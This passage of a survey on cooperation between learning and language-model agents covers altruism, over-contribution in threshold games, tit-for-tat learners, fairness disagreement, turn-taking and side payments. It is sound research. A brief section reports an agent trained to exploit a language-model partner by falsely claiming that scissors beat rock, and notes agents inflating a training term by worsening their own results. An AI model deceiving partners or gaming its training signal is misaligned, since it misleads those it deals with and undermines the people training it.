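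Altruism has the opposite effect in the exam, although it too has a better equilibrium where both players choose A, which here means studying. A selfish student studies whatever the other does, but at α = 1 a student studies only if the chance that the other studies is above 1/3. As long as a + d exceeds b + c, as it does in both games, p* falls with altruism if b is greater than c and rises if b is less than c. The effect therefore depends on who does worse when only one player chooses A. Only the hunter bears the loss from hunting alone, so concern for the partner is no reason to avoid the risk, whereas a student who studies alone does well at the other's expense, which gives an altruistic student a reason not to study.

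Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the prediction with neural-network agents that learned by trial and error. In the basic game, they trained 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds at each setting, and agents chose 5% of their actions at random. Pairs reached the better equilibrium more often when one or both agents gave weight to the other's reward. When only one agent was altruistic, it kept hunting long enough for its selfish partner to learn that hunting is worthwhile.

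They then used three games on a five-by-five grid. In Harvest, a player can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both players 2 points. In another game, the players gain points by stepping together along a path, and if one leaves it, the other receives a penalty that grows with the distance they have covered. The third is a Stag Hunt with a moving stag. Altruism helped in all three games, though least in the Stag Hunt. When only one agent was altruistic, its own reward also rose, so a designer who cared only about that agent would still have a reason to make it altruistic.

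These results depend on a partner that can learn to respond. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn against giving the partner's reward more weight than the agent's own, because in games that are only partly Stag Hunts, the agent may hurt itself more than it helps its partner.

*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) gives a more general reason to expect good results from altruism when all players share the same weight. It proves that in symmetric games, gradually increasing altruism can lower the total only at an unstable equilibrium, roughly one where a small disturbance gives players an incentive to move further away. The Stag Hunt has such an equilibrium, in which both players hunt with probability p*. As α rises from 0 to 1, the expected total there falls from 2 to about 0.9, but learners are unlikely to stay at it.

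Milchtaich's result covers how a single equilibrium shifts as altruism grows. It doesn't rule out a jump from one equilibrium to another, as when the students stop studying or player 1 begins to lend the machine. Those games have only a few separate actions, and the equilibria with lower total welfare are stable.

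## Sacrificing more than the group needs

In a two-player game, what one player gives up usually benefits the other. In a larger group, several players may sacrifice for the same benefit, and once enough of them have done so, further sacrifices can be useless. A sacrifice that benefits nobody else isn't a concession, and it lowers total welfare by at least as much as the player making it loses.

### Making room for the neighbours

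In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 language-model agents choose where to live among nine city blocks, each with room for 50. If residents fill a share ρ of a block's places, each gets a payoff of 2ρ when the block is at most half full and 1.5 − ρ when it is fuller. The total payoff is highest when every block has 25 residents, who get 1 each.

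Suppose one block has 30 residents and another has 20. An agent that moves from the fuller block to the emptier one lowers its own payoff from 0.90 to 0.84, but the others in the two blocks gain 1.38 in total. If every block already has 25 residents, an agent that moves out to make room for its neighbours loses 0.02, and the others lose 1.46 in total.

Li and colleagues sorted moves by their effect on the mover's payoff and on the total. They called a move that hurt the mover "altruistic sacrifice" if the total rose, "pointless self-harm" if it stayed the same and "lose-lose" if it fell. But the second kind of move is a transfer, because the total includes the mover's own payoff. If the mover loses 1 and the total stays the same, the others have gained 1 between them.

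Some sacrifice helped in this city. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all reached the highest total, and 31% to 54% of their moves raised the total without benefiting the mover. Groups of o1-mini and o3-mini made almost no such moves and settled at about 86% of the maximum. When the researchers added a public message board, DeepSeek-V3.1 still reached the highest total, but 36% of its moves along the way were lose-lose.

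### A target that may not be worth reaching

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* examines a collective-risk game in which the limit is sharper. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees each player's contribution. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all those units with probability p.

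Let X be the final size of the pool. The players started with 240 units between them, so the expected total is

W = 240 − X if X is at least 120,

W = (1 − p)(240 − X) if X is below 120.

Both below and above the target, a larger pool lowers the total. The total is therefore highest with either a pool of exactly 120, which leaves 120 units, or an empty pool, which leaves 240(1 − p) on average. Contributing nothing is better only when p is below one half.

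An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. At p = 0.9, six players who each contribute this share raise the group's expected wealth from 24 to 120 units. At p = 0 there is no catastrophe to prevent, so the same contributions only halve the group's wealth.

This comparison applies before anyone has paid. Players can't get their contributions back, so a group with X already in the pool does better to finish if 120 > (1 − p)(240 − X). At p = 0.1, this holds once the pool reaches about 107 units. The remaining payments then raise the expected total, although the group would have been better off never starting.

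Self-interested players can reach the best outcome. When p is below 1, it is a Nash equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a single player has only 40 units and can't reach the target alone. In every other equilibrium, the pool is exactly 120 and nobody pays more than 40p, because a player asked for more would do better to pay nothing and take the risk. Six payments of at most 40p can add up to 120 only if p is at least one half.

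### Paying when nothing is at stake

The researchers first had six copies of the same model play together, with ten games at each of 11 risk levels. At p = 0, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. The other four models still contributed, with Qwen3-235B giving 18.0 units per player, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 20.9 and Grok 4.20 37.4. The table shows the percentage of the highest attainable total that each model's groups lost.

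| Risk p | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen | Grok | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 94 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 45 | 45 | 46 | 78 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 38 | 39 | 45 | 64 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 29 | 31 | 46 | 76 | 43 |
| 0.4 | 22 | 17 | 26 | 46 | 78 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 47 | 68 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 56 | 73 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 35 | 68 | 71 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 0.2 | 9 | 78 | 94 | 38 |
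| 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 27 | 89 | 91 | 43 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 99.5 | 49 |

Nearly every Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player contributed 2 units in every round regardless of the risk p, which is wasteful when p is low and close to optimal when p is 0.5 or higher. Grok 4.20's groups usually reached the target of 120 by round 7, and each player then contributed another 13 units on average. Qwen3-235B's players contributed 2 units in almost every round until the last, when 95% of them contributed nothing, and their groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games. At p = 0.9, their expected group total was about 13 units, compared with 24 if nobody had contributed.

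Across all five models, half of the loss came from contributions made when p was below one half, and another 30% came from contributions beyond 120. Failing to reach a worthwhile target caused only 19%.

Caution might explain some of the payments at low risk, since a player who fears ending up with nothing may prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40. It can't explain payments at p = 0, where a player who pays nothing keeps 40 for certain. Some models also judged the odds correctly. When asked separately which plan paid more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were right at least 99% of the time, yet they contributed about the same at every risk level. Human groups in the original 2008 experiment did respond to the risk, with half reaching the target at p = 0.9 and none at p = 0.1.

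### Only your own payoff matters

In the standard prompt, the researchers called the pool a "climate account" and wrote that the group "must" reach the target, but gave the player no goal of its own. Replacing this with neutral wording made little difference at p = 0. They then added a sentence telling the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player.

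| Model | Neutral wording, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0.1 | Own payoff only, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Instructing a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 players to be selfish raised the total from 132 to 238 at p = 0. A payment that helps nobody also hurts the player who makes it, so a selfish player has reason to avoid it.

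The instruction did much less to make the models weigh the size of the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a small contribution at p = 0.1 to an equal share at p = 0.9. The researchers tried just one phrasing and never asked the models to maximise the group's payoff, so it is possible that any clear goal would have stopped the waste at p = 0.

### Partners that never change

Next, the researchers put one model in a group with five scripted players. If the five always pay 0, the pool can't rise above 40. If they always pay 4, they put in 200 by themselves. In both cases the model's contributions benefit nobody, so its best strategy is to pay nothing. The models paid something in all 500 of these games.

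The models didn't know that their partners were following a script, so some early payments may have been a sensible way to test them. But by the end of round 7 at the latest, the record of past payments showed that nothing the model did could change the outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna then stopped paying almost completely, but the other two models continued.

| Units paid after the outcome was certain | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 4 |
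|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The prompt left out the running total of the pool, so arithmetic errors may account for part of this.

Withholding a small payment can do far more damage than wasting one. When its five partners always paid 2, Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool at 118, short of the target. At p = 0.9, saving those 2 units lowers the group's expected total payoff from 120 to 12.2.

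### When overpaying protects the group

A group that contributes more than 120 can absorb such a shortfall. The researchers also tested mixed groups, and the table shows the results for one Qwen3-235B player with five players of another model. The last column gives the sum of the six players' average payoffs at p = 0.5, where the highest attainable total is 120.

| The other five players | Games that reached the target | Total at p = 0.5 |
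|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11 of 30 | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 of 30 | 84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 of 30 | 114 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30 of 30 | 42 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target when it played only with copies of itself, but its groups paid exactly 120, so one missing payment made them fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 players paid about 21 units each, and this small margin covered the missing payment. Grok 4.20's groups were just as safe, but they paid so much that their total welfare was half that of the groups that often failed. At p = 0.9, total welfare was 55 with five Gemini players and 114 with five Claude players.

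The value of a margin depends on how likely a shortfall is. Suppose a group is on course for exactly 120, and there is a probability q that one player skips a payment of 2. If another player adds 2 units as a precaution, the group loses 2 when nobody skips. When somebody does, the precaution raises the expected total from 122(1 − p) to 120. On average the extra payment is worth making if

q > 1/(61p).

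That is about 2% at p = 0.9 and 3% at p = 0.5. Larger margins are worthwhile only if larger shortfalls are likely.

Other players can limit the waste by contributing less when someone else contributes too much. In groups with five Grok 4.20 players, one GPT-5.6 Luna player contributed only 10.5 units, and one Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player contributed 14.6. Their low contributions benefited them and increased total welfare, since the Grok 4.20 players contributed more than enough to reach the target.

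### Starving beside a lake full of fish

Restraint can also go too far when a group shares a resource that its members need to live on. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated ten villagers who fish in the same lake. Each villager chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. With R fish in the lake and a fishing efficiency of α, its catch is αeR. If R⁺ fish are left after everyone has fished, the stock in the next round is

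R⁺ + rR⁺(1 − R⁺/K),

where r is the growth rate and K = 300 is the most fish the lake can hold.

The fish stock grows fastest when the lake is half full and stops growing when the lake is full. With r = 0.6, leaving one extra fish in a lake of 60 adds 1.36 fish to the next round, but in a lake of 240 it adds only 0.64, because crowding slows the growth of the whole stock.

Each villager must eat a fixed amount of fish every round. It saves any surplus and starves if its savings fall below zero. Gupta and colleagues measured survival as the number of rounds until the stock collapsed or the first villager starved. They measured efficiency as the group's catch divided by the largest catch the lake could sustain. The largest sustainable catch is 45 fish per round when r = 0.6 and 15 when r = 0.2. An efficiency above 1 can't last. A value below 1 may mean that the villagers are catching too little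 or have already emptied the lake.

Language models played the villagers without knowing these equations. They could see one another's effort and payoffs, punish others, and vote on a shared rule. Some began with altruistic advice, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with advice to catch as much as possible. The experiment covered seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each setting.

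In the rich lake (r = 0.6), groups of the smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish. Groups that started out altruistic sometimes caught too little and starved. In the harsh lake (r = 0.2), three larger models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, survived longer when they started out altruistic. The smaller models collapsed early in that lake, whatever advice they began with.

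Simulations with simple rule-following villagers also favoured altruists in the harsh lake. In the rich lake, mixed groups did best, and selfish villagers did better than altruists. The results for language models are less clear. In the rich lake, the starting attitude explained only about 2% of the variation in survival, compared with 28% for the choice of model. There was no significant evidence that the attitude affected some models more than others, so the claim that altruism hurt the smaller models in particular is weakly supported.

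DeepSeek-R1 survived longest in the rich lake, often to the 50-round limit. In the researchers' example, its villagers cut their effort from 1.0 to 0.6 within ten rounds, then later allowed slightly more fishing and arranged support for those running short. GPT-4o's villagers lowered their limit in steps to 0.6 and never raised it. Its groups typically lasted about 30 rounds.

### Large groups select selfish strategies

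If people copy whichever agents earn the most, a large group is more likely to end up with too little cooperation than too much. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for repeated games with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code, so hundreds of agents could play without further calls to the model.

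One of their games also has a threshold. Each contributor gives up 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. The totals per round for a group of 64 are:

| Contributors | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64 |
| 31 | 33 |
| 32 | 160 |
| 64 | 128 |

The collective strategies contributed too much in this game. Groups did best when only about half their members used them.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an agent defined by a model and an attitude. The agents played in random groups of 4 or 64. After at least four games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy the other user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations. In the table, welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

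| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the threshold game, a group of 64 would score 24% if nobody contributed, so the few contributions that survived selection achieved almost nothing.

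In the public-good game, group size affects whether cooperation can spread. The game doubles every contribution and divides the result equally, so each contribution of 1 raises the total by 1, however much players have already given. But a player who keeps its unit earns 1 more than a contributor in the same group, so cooperation can spread only if cooperators are often grouped together. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator in a group of four has a one in eight chance that the other three also cooperate, while in a group of 64 the chance that all the others cooperate is practically zero.

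Excessive sacrifice can speed up the decline in the threshold game. If 40 of the 64 players contribute, one who stops gains 1 and harms nobody, so the total rises too. Other players then have a reason to copy that player, and nothing in the process stops them when 32 contributors remain.

Selection doesn't always favour the player that contributes least. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, when the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed slightly less than its partners. At p = 0.9, this selection led to a success rate of 47%, compared with 76% for models picked at random. But when a population of 30 formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. In the larger population, players whose group failed also had to compete with players from groups that succeeded.

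Both simulations assume that users choose agents only by how much the agents earn. Willis and colleagues also gave the agents no way to communicate or recognise one another, so the collapse in large groups occurred without any institutions to support cooperation.

### Testing whether a sacrifice was useful

An evaluator can replay a recorded game without the sacrifice, keep everyone else's actions the same, and check whether the others end up with less. A payment into a pool that has already reached 120 fails this test, whatever the agent believed about its partners, because the others would have ended up with just as much without it. The same method can show where a sacrifice was missing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* replaced Qwen3-235B's last-round payments of 0 with payments of 2 and found that 298 of the 323 mixed groups that included the model and missed the target would have reached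 it.

Replaying a game with one action changed can make a useful safety margin look like waste. If the pool ends at 124, the group would still have succeeded if any one payment of 2 had been withheld, but the margin might have protected the group if a partner had failed to pay. The evaluator therefore needs to compare whole strategies over many games, including some in which a partner fails to pay. When a resource regrows, the replay also has to run for many more rounds, because a fish left in the lake may not feed anyone until later.

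## Concessions that are conditional, alternated or paid for

An agent can attach terms to a concession. It can cooperate only as long as its partner does, it can take turns with its partner at giving way, or the partner's owner can pay it to give way. Such terms prevent some of the losses from unconditional concessions, but they can fail. The agents may disagree about what is fair, they may never learn the pattern, or two of them may make a deal that harms a third.

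### Tit-for-tat for agents that are still learning

Tit-for-tat is easy to follow when cooperation is a single visible action. A learning agent acts partly at random and keeps changing, so its partner can't tell from one move whether it is selfish or still exploring. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, deal with this through a method they call learning tit-for-tat. The agents' owners first agree on a welfare function, which in the experiments is the sum of both rewards. Each agent then works as follows:

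1. It trains one strategy that maximises the sum of the rewards and another that minimises its partner's reward, for use as punishment.
2. It fits two models to its partner's recent actions. One assumes that the partner is also learning to maximise the sum, with an unknown amount of random exploration. The other can match any behaviour.
3. After each episode of 20 rounds, it compares the two models. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, it punishes for one episode.
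4. It announces the punishment, so that its partner doesn't mistake it for defection and retaliate.

The agent resamples its records many times and punishes if the cooperative model fits worse in at least a fraction q of the samples. An agent with q = 0.95 therefore needs stronger evidence before it punishes than one with q = 0.55.

Clifton and Riché tested the method in the same Prisoner's Dilemma as the shaping experiments, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. They also built an exploiter, which simulates the patient agent's test and defects whenever it predicts that it won't be detected. The table shows average payoffs over the first 4,000 rounds.

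| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | −1.11 | −1.11 | −2.22 |
| Suspicious | Suspicious | −1.28 | −1.20 | −2.48 |
| Patient | Exploiter | −1.41 | −0.98 | −2.39 |
| Suspicious | Exploiter | −0.91 | −1.81 | −2.72 |

Two suspicious agents earn less than two patient ones, probably because they punish partners that were cooperating all along. Against the exploiter, the suspicious agent earns 0.50 more than the patient one, but the exploiter earns 0.83 less, so suspicion protects the agent but lowers the total. Standard errors reach 0.1, so the smaller differences are uncertain. All four pairs eventually reached mutual cooperation. Against a naive selfish learner, the agent kept punishing and earned little itself.

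### Disagreement about what is fair

Learning tit-for-tat depends on the owners choosing the same welfare function. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when owners choose different ones, using games that include an asymmetric Battle of the Sexes.

| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays B | 4, 1 (total 5) | 0, 0 (total 0) |
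| Player 1 plays S | 0, 0 (total 0) | 2, 2 (total 4) |

Three defensible principles lead to different choices. The utilitarian rule favours B, the egalitarian rule favours S, and maximising the product of the players' average payoffs favours tossing a coin between B and S, which gives them 3 and 1.5.

If the pair is at B and player 1 accepts player 2's egalitarian rule, player 1 loses 2, player 2 gains 1, and the total falls from 5 to 4. If each player would otherwise have insisted on its own rule, the same concession raises the total from 0 to 4. Player 1 therefore produces a higher expected total by insisting on B than by conceding only if player 2 gives in more than 80% of the time.

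Stastny and colleagues trained agents with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which resembles Clifton and Riché's method except that the agents finish learning before they meet. Some agents maximised the sum of the rewards, and others maximised an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty when the rewards are unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, where only one outcome looks like cooperation, independently trained agents usually cooperated. In the lopsided games, agents did worse with unfamiliar partners than with the ones they had trained with. The drop was slight when both agents maximised the same function and much larger when they maximised different ones.

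The shaping method LOLA had the same problem, although it does not use a welfare function. Its training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate.

In the lopsided Battle of the Sexes, agents that disagreed kept choosing different options, while in a lopsided version of the Coin Game they punished each other. The two agents in the Coin Game can take a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. A "disagreement coin" appears at the same time, and only the agent of its colour can take it. Sharing the cooperation coin every time maximises the sum of their rewards. But an inequity-averse agent with the smaller reward will sometimes take the disagreement coin to catch up, and a utilitarian partner treats this as defection.

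The researchers scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result under either welfare function. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, but a utilitarian agent with an inequity-averse partner scored 0.12. When these two agents swapped welfare functions, the pair scored 0.92, probably because the inequity-averse agent then had the larger reward and would have let its partner take extra coins, but the utilitarian partner never took them.

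To reduce such failures, Stastny and colleagues built norm-adaptive agents, which accept a set of welfare functions. If the partner seems to follow a different welfare function, the agent draws a new one at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour it classes as real defection. A utilitarian agent scored 0.69 with a partner that accepted both functions, and two agents that accepted both scored 0.91. In the lopsided Battle of the Sexes, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

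### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts several rules will end up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one. The table shows what this means for owners in the lopsided Battle of the Sexes, assuming that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either rule. It excludes the rounds the agents need to find a common rule.

| | Player 2 accepts only the egalitarian rule | Player 2 accepts both rules |
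|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only the utilitarian rule | 0, 0 (total 0) | 4, 1 (total 5) |
| Player 1 accepts both rules | 2, 2 (total 4) | 3, 1.5 (total 4.5) |

Each owner wants a rigid agent if the other's agent is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is rigid. The owners are therefore playing Chicken when they choose their agents, so the option of a flexible agent only moves the conflict from the original game to that choice.

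Better engineering can't remove this trade-off. Suppose player 1 follows a utilitarian strategy and player 2 an egalitarian one, and each strategy is half of an equilibrium. Player 2 can't earn more than 1, because otherwise it would have a reason to leave the utilitarian equilibrium. By the same argument, player 1 can't earn more than 2. Their total is therefore at most 3, compared with 4 or 5 when they agree. An agent that does better against such a partner is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so another player can exploit it. The total can also be much lower than 3, since Stastny and colleagues prove that some pairs of strategies, each optimal under its own welfare function, lead both agents to punish each other indefinitely.

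Both methods also assume that the agents know each other's true rewards. Suppose two utilitarian agents would otherwise choose B, but player 2's owner falsely reports that S is worth 4 to player 2. The reported total at S is then 6, so the agents choose S. Player 2 gains 1, and the true total falls from 5 to 4.

### Teaching language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to cooperate conditionally without giving them a test for defection. Reinforcement learning usually strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage, which is how much more reward followed than expected. Their method, Advantage Alignment, adds a second term. For agent 1's action in round t, the weight is

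A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds],

where A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. If agent 1 has been doing well, the bracket is positive and training strengthens actions that help agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing badly, training strengthens actions that hurt agent 2.

The researchers used the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing goods, each with ten rounds. In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and an item is worth 1 or 10 to each of them. In Trust-and-Split, the players exchange messages and then divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. If the players ask for more than there is, they share in proportion to their requests. Two greedy players get five coins each and earn 50 and 5, a total of 55, while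 giving all ten coins to the player who values them more would bring a total of 100.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made every tested model family play greedily in all three games. The results below are average payoffs per round for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, over eight training runs with Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5, 82.5 (total 165) | 27.5, 27.5 (total 55) |
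| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 (total 210) | 17.5, 50.6 (total 68) |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 (total 169) | 26.2, 30.0 (total 56) |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 (total 237) | 44.9, 37.1 (total 82) |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8, 109.8 (total 220) | 41.6, 41.6 (total 83) |

Against a greedy partner in Split No-Comm, an Advantage Alignment agent earns 13.7 more than a cooperative agent, but the pair's combined earnings are 41.5 lower. The same happens on a smaller scale in Trust-and-Split. If the greedy partner never changes, refusing to concede lowers the total.

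Piche and colleagues also tested, in Trust-and-Split, whether a partner can learn from such refusals. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, and the new agent learned to cooperate. When they instead trained a new agent against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B at a low reasoning setting, the new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock in the hand game that decides who values the coins more.

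The training is not reliable yet. In each of the dividing games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. If β was too large, agents could increase the added term by making their own results worse, since two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. Without the added term, the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. The method needs both agents' rewards during training, but the finished model does not need them. Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the dividing games.

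### Taking turns

Some conflicts need no punishment because the players can take turns getting the better outcome. In the Battle of the Exes, two former partners prefer the same venue but want to avoid each other. If they go to different venues, the one at the better venue gets 3 and the other gets 2, but if they meet, both get nothing. One player could always give way and get 2 each time. If they alternate instead, each averages 2.5 and the total is still 5 per round.

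Each turn transfers 1 from one player to the other without changing the total, and the next round reverses the transfer. A player can't gain within a round by going out of turn, because it would get 0 instead of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player that goes first has only a slight advantage, averaging 2.53 to the other's 2.47.

Alternating between two outcomes gives the average of their totals, so it preserves the highest total only if both outcomes reach it. The two companies that claimed the same radio frequency would average 5 each by taking turns, compared with 4 each by sharing it. In the lopsided Battle of the Sexes, alternating between B and S lowers the total from 5 to 4.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, taking turns defecting gives each player an average of 0.4, less than the 0.5 from steady cooperation.

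Cumulative payoffs don't reveal whether agents take turns. If one player wins the first fifty rounds and the other wins the next fifty, their payoffs match those of strict alternation. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, therefore propose measures that depend on the order of wins. Under perfect alternation, each of n agents wins exactly once in every run of n consecutive rounds. Their main measure, CALT, scores each such run as

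(f/τ)² × [sum of (n − Y) over the rounds] / [n(n − 1)],

and averages the scores. Here f is the number of different agents that reached the prize at least once, τ is the total number of arrivals and Y is the number of arrivals in a given round. For two agents, a win by each scores 1, two wins by the same agent score 0.25, and a tie followed by a single win scores 0.22. Agents that each win twice in a row before switching average 0.625, although both win half the time.

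The researchers tested learners in the Honey-Jar Game, where agents race to a jar. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all agents arrive together, each of them gets a small share, and if all the agents arrive together, they get nothing. An agent that gives way does worse than in the Battle of the Exes, getting 0 instead of 2.

The learners used Q-learning, which uses experience to estimate the value of each action in each situation. In the version below, they could also see who had won the previous round, which is enough information for two agents to alternate.

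| Number of agents | CALT, Q-learners | CALT, random play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

The learners alternated less than agents that moved at random. With five learners, the lowest cumulative reward was 96% of the highest, so a conventional fairness measure would not have revealed the lack of alternation. Scores rose early in training and then fell as the agents explored less. A neural-network learner did no better with three agents.

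The learners collided often and collected at most 68% of the available reward, while two random agents collected 82%. A low CALT score doesn't by itself mean a low total, since one agent that always wins alone brings in 100 every round.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that simple learners fail to connect the immediate loss from giving way with its benefit, which comes only if the others reciprocate several rounds later. More capable agents may do better. In earlier experiments, some pairs of people playing the Battle of the Exes came close to perfect alternation, and turn-taking was more common when players could see each other move.

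### Paying for a concession

A payment between two players doesn't itself change their total welfare, but it can raise that total by making a better outcome worth choosing. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies owners who decide in advance how much their agents will pay each other for each possible outcome. The agents then play many rounds and treat the payments as part of their reward. Each agent uses a no-regret method, so in the long run it does about as well as it would have by always playing its best single action.

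In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, two such agents learn to defect and get 0.2 each. If player 1's owner promises to pay player 2 slightly more than 0.2 whenever player 2 plays A and player 1 plays B, player 2 does slightly better by cooperating. Player 1 ends up with just under 0.6 and player 2 with just over 0.2, so the total doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If player 2 cooperated unconditionally, the actions and the total would be the same, but player 2 would get nothing.

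Player 1's owner also promises a very large payment to player 2 if player 1 ever plays A. Player 1 quickly learns never to play A, so the promise costs almost nothing. The promise is meant to stop the other owner from buying player 1's cooperation in turn.

Kolumbus and colleagues set the lone cooperator's payoff to 0 and that of mutual defection to 1. In this game, an owner gains by paying for a concession only if the lone defector's payoff is above 2, that is, only if one-sided cooperation has a higher total than mutual defection. The lone defector's payoff of 0.8 becomes 4 on this scale, so the condition holds. It fails in the variant where a lone cooperator gets −0.6, because player 2 would need 0.8 to cooperate and player 1 would gain only 0.6.

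The payments still don't bring the pair to the highest total of 1.0. If player 1 cooperates too, player 2 needs a payment of 0.3 not to defect. That would leave player 1 with 0.2, no more than it gets from mutual defection and much less than the 0.6 it gets from paying player 2 to cooperate alone.

Payments work better in a Stag Hunt, where the best outcome is already an equilibrium. In one version, each player gets 2 if both hunt, gets 1 by gathering and loses 2 by hunting alone. Player 1's owner can promise to pay player 2 slightly more than 3 whenever player 2 hunts alone. Hunting is then better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, and player 1 learns to hunt too. Once both hunt, the owner pays nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that whenever the outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium that the agents fail to reach, some owner can profit by steering them there.

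With only two players, an equilibrium in payments never leaves either player worse off than having no payments. An owner who would lose could restore the original game by returning everything its agent receives and stopping its own payments. The players may still reach the worse of two deals. In the paper's opening example, total welfare is 2/3 without payments and either 2 or 1 with them, depending on which player pays the other to cooperate.

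These results require promises the other side can rely on. Cobben and colleagues word their side-payment offer for language models to guarantee the money once someone has verified that the model complied.

The protection for two players doesn't cover a third party. Suppose two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth 1 to one of them and 0.5 to the other, and the winner pays its own bid. Without payments between them, common learning methods bring the price to about 0.5. The owner of the higher-value bidder can do better by paying the other agent 0.25 whenever that agent bids zero. Both agents then bid lower, and the lower-value bidder sometimes wins. The table uses the formulas of Kolumbus and colleagues.

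| | Higher-value bidder | Lower-value bidder | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Payments | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The bidders together gain 0.31 and the seller loses 0.40. Total welfare falls by about 9%, close to the largest loss possible in this auction, because the bidder who values the item less wins it in 18% of rounds. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, payments for concessions can reduce the seller's income to almost nothing without lowering total welfare, since the higher-value bidder still wins.
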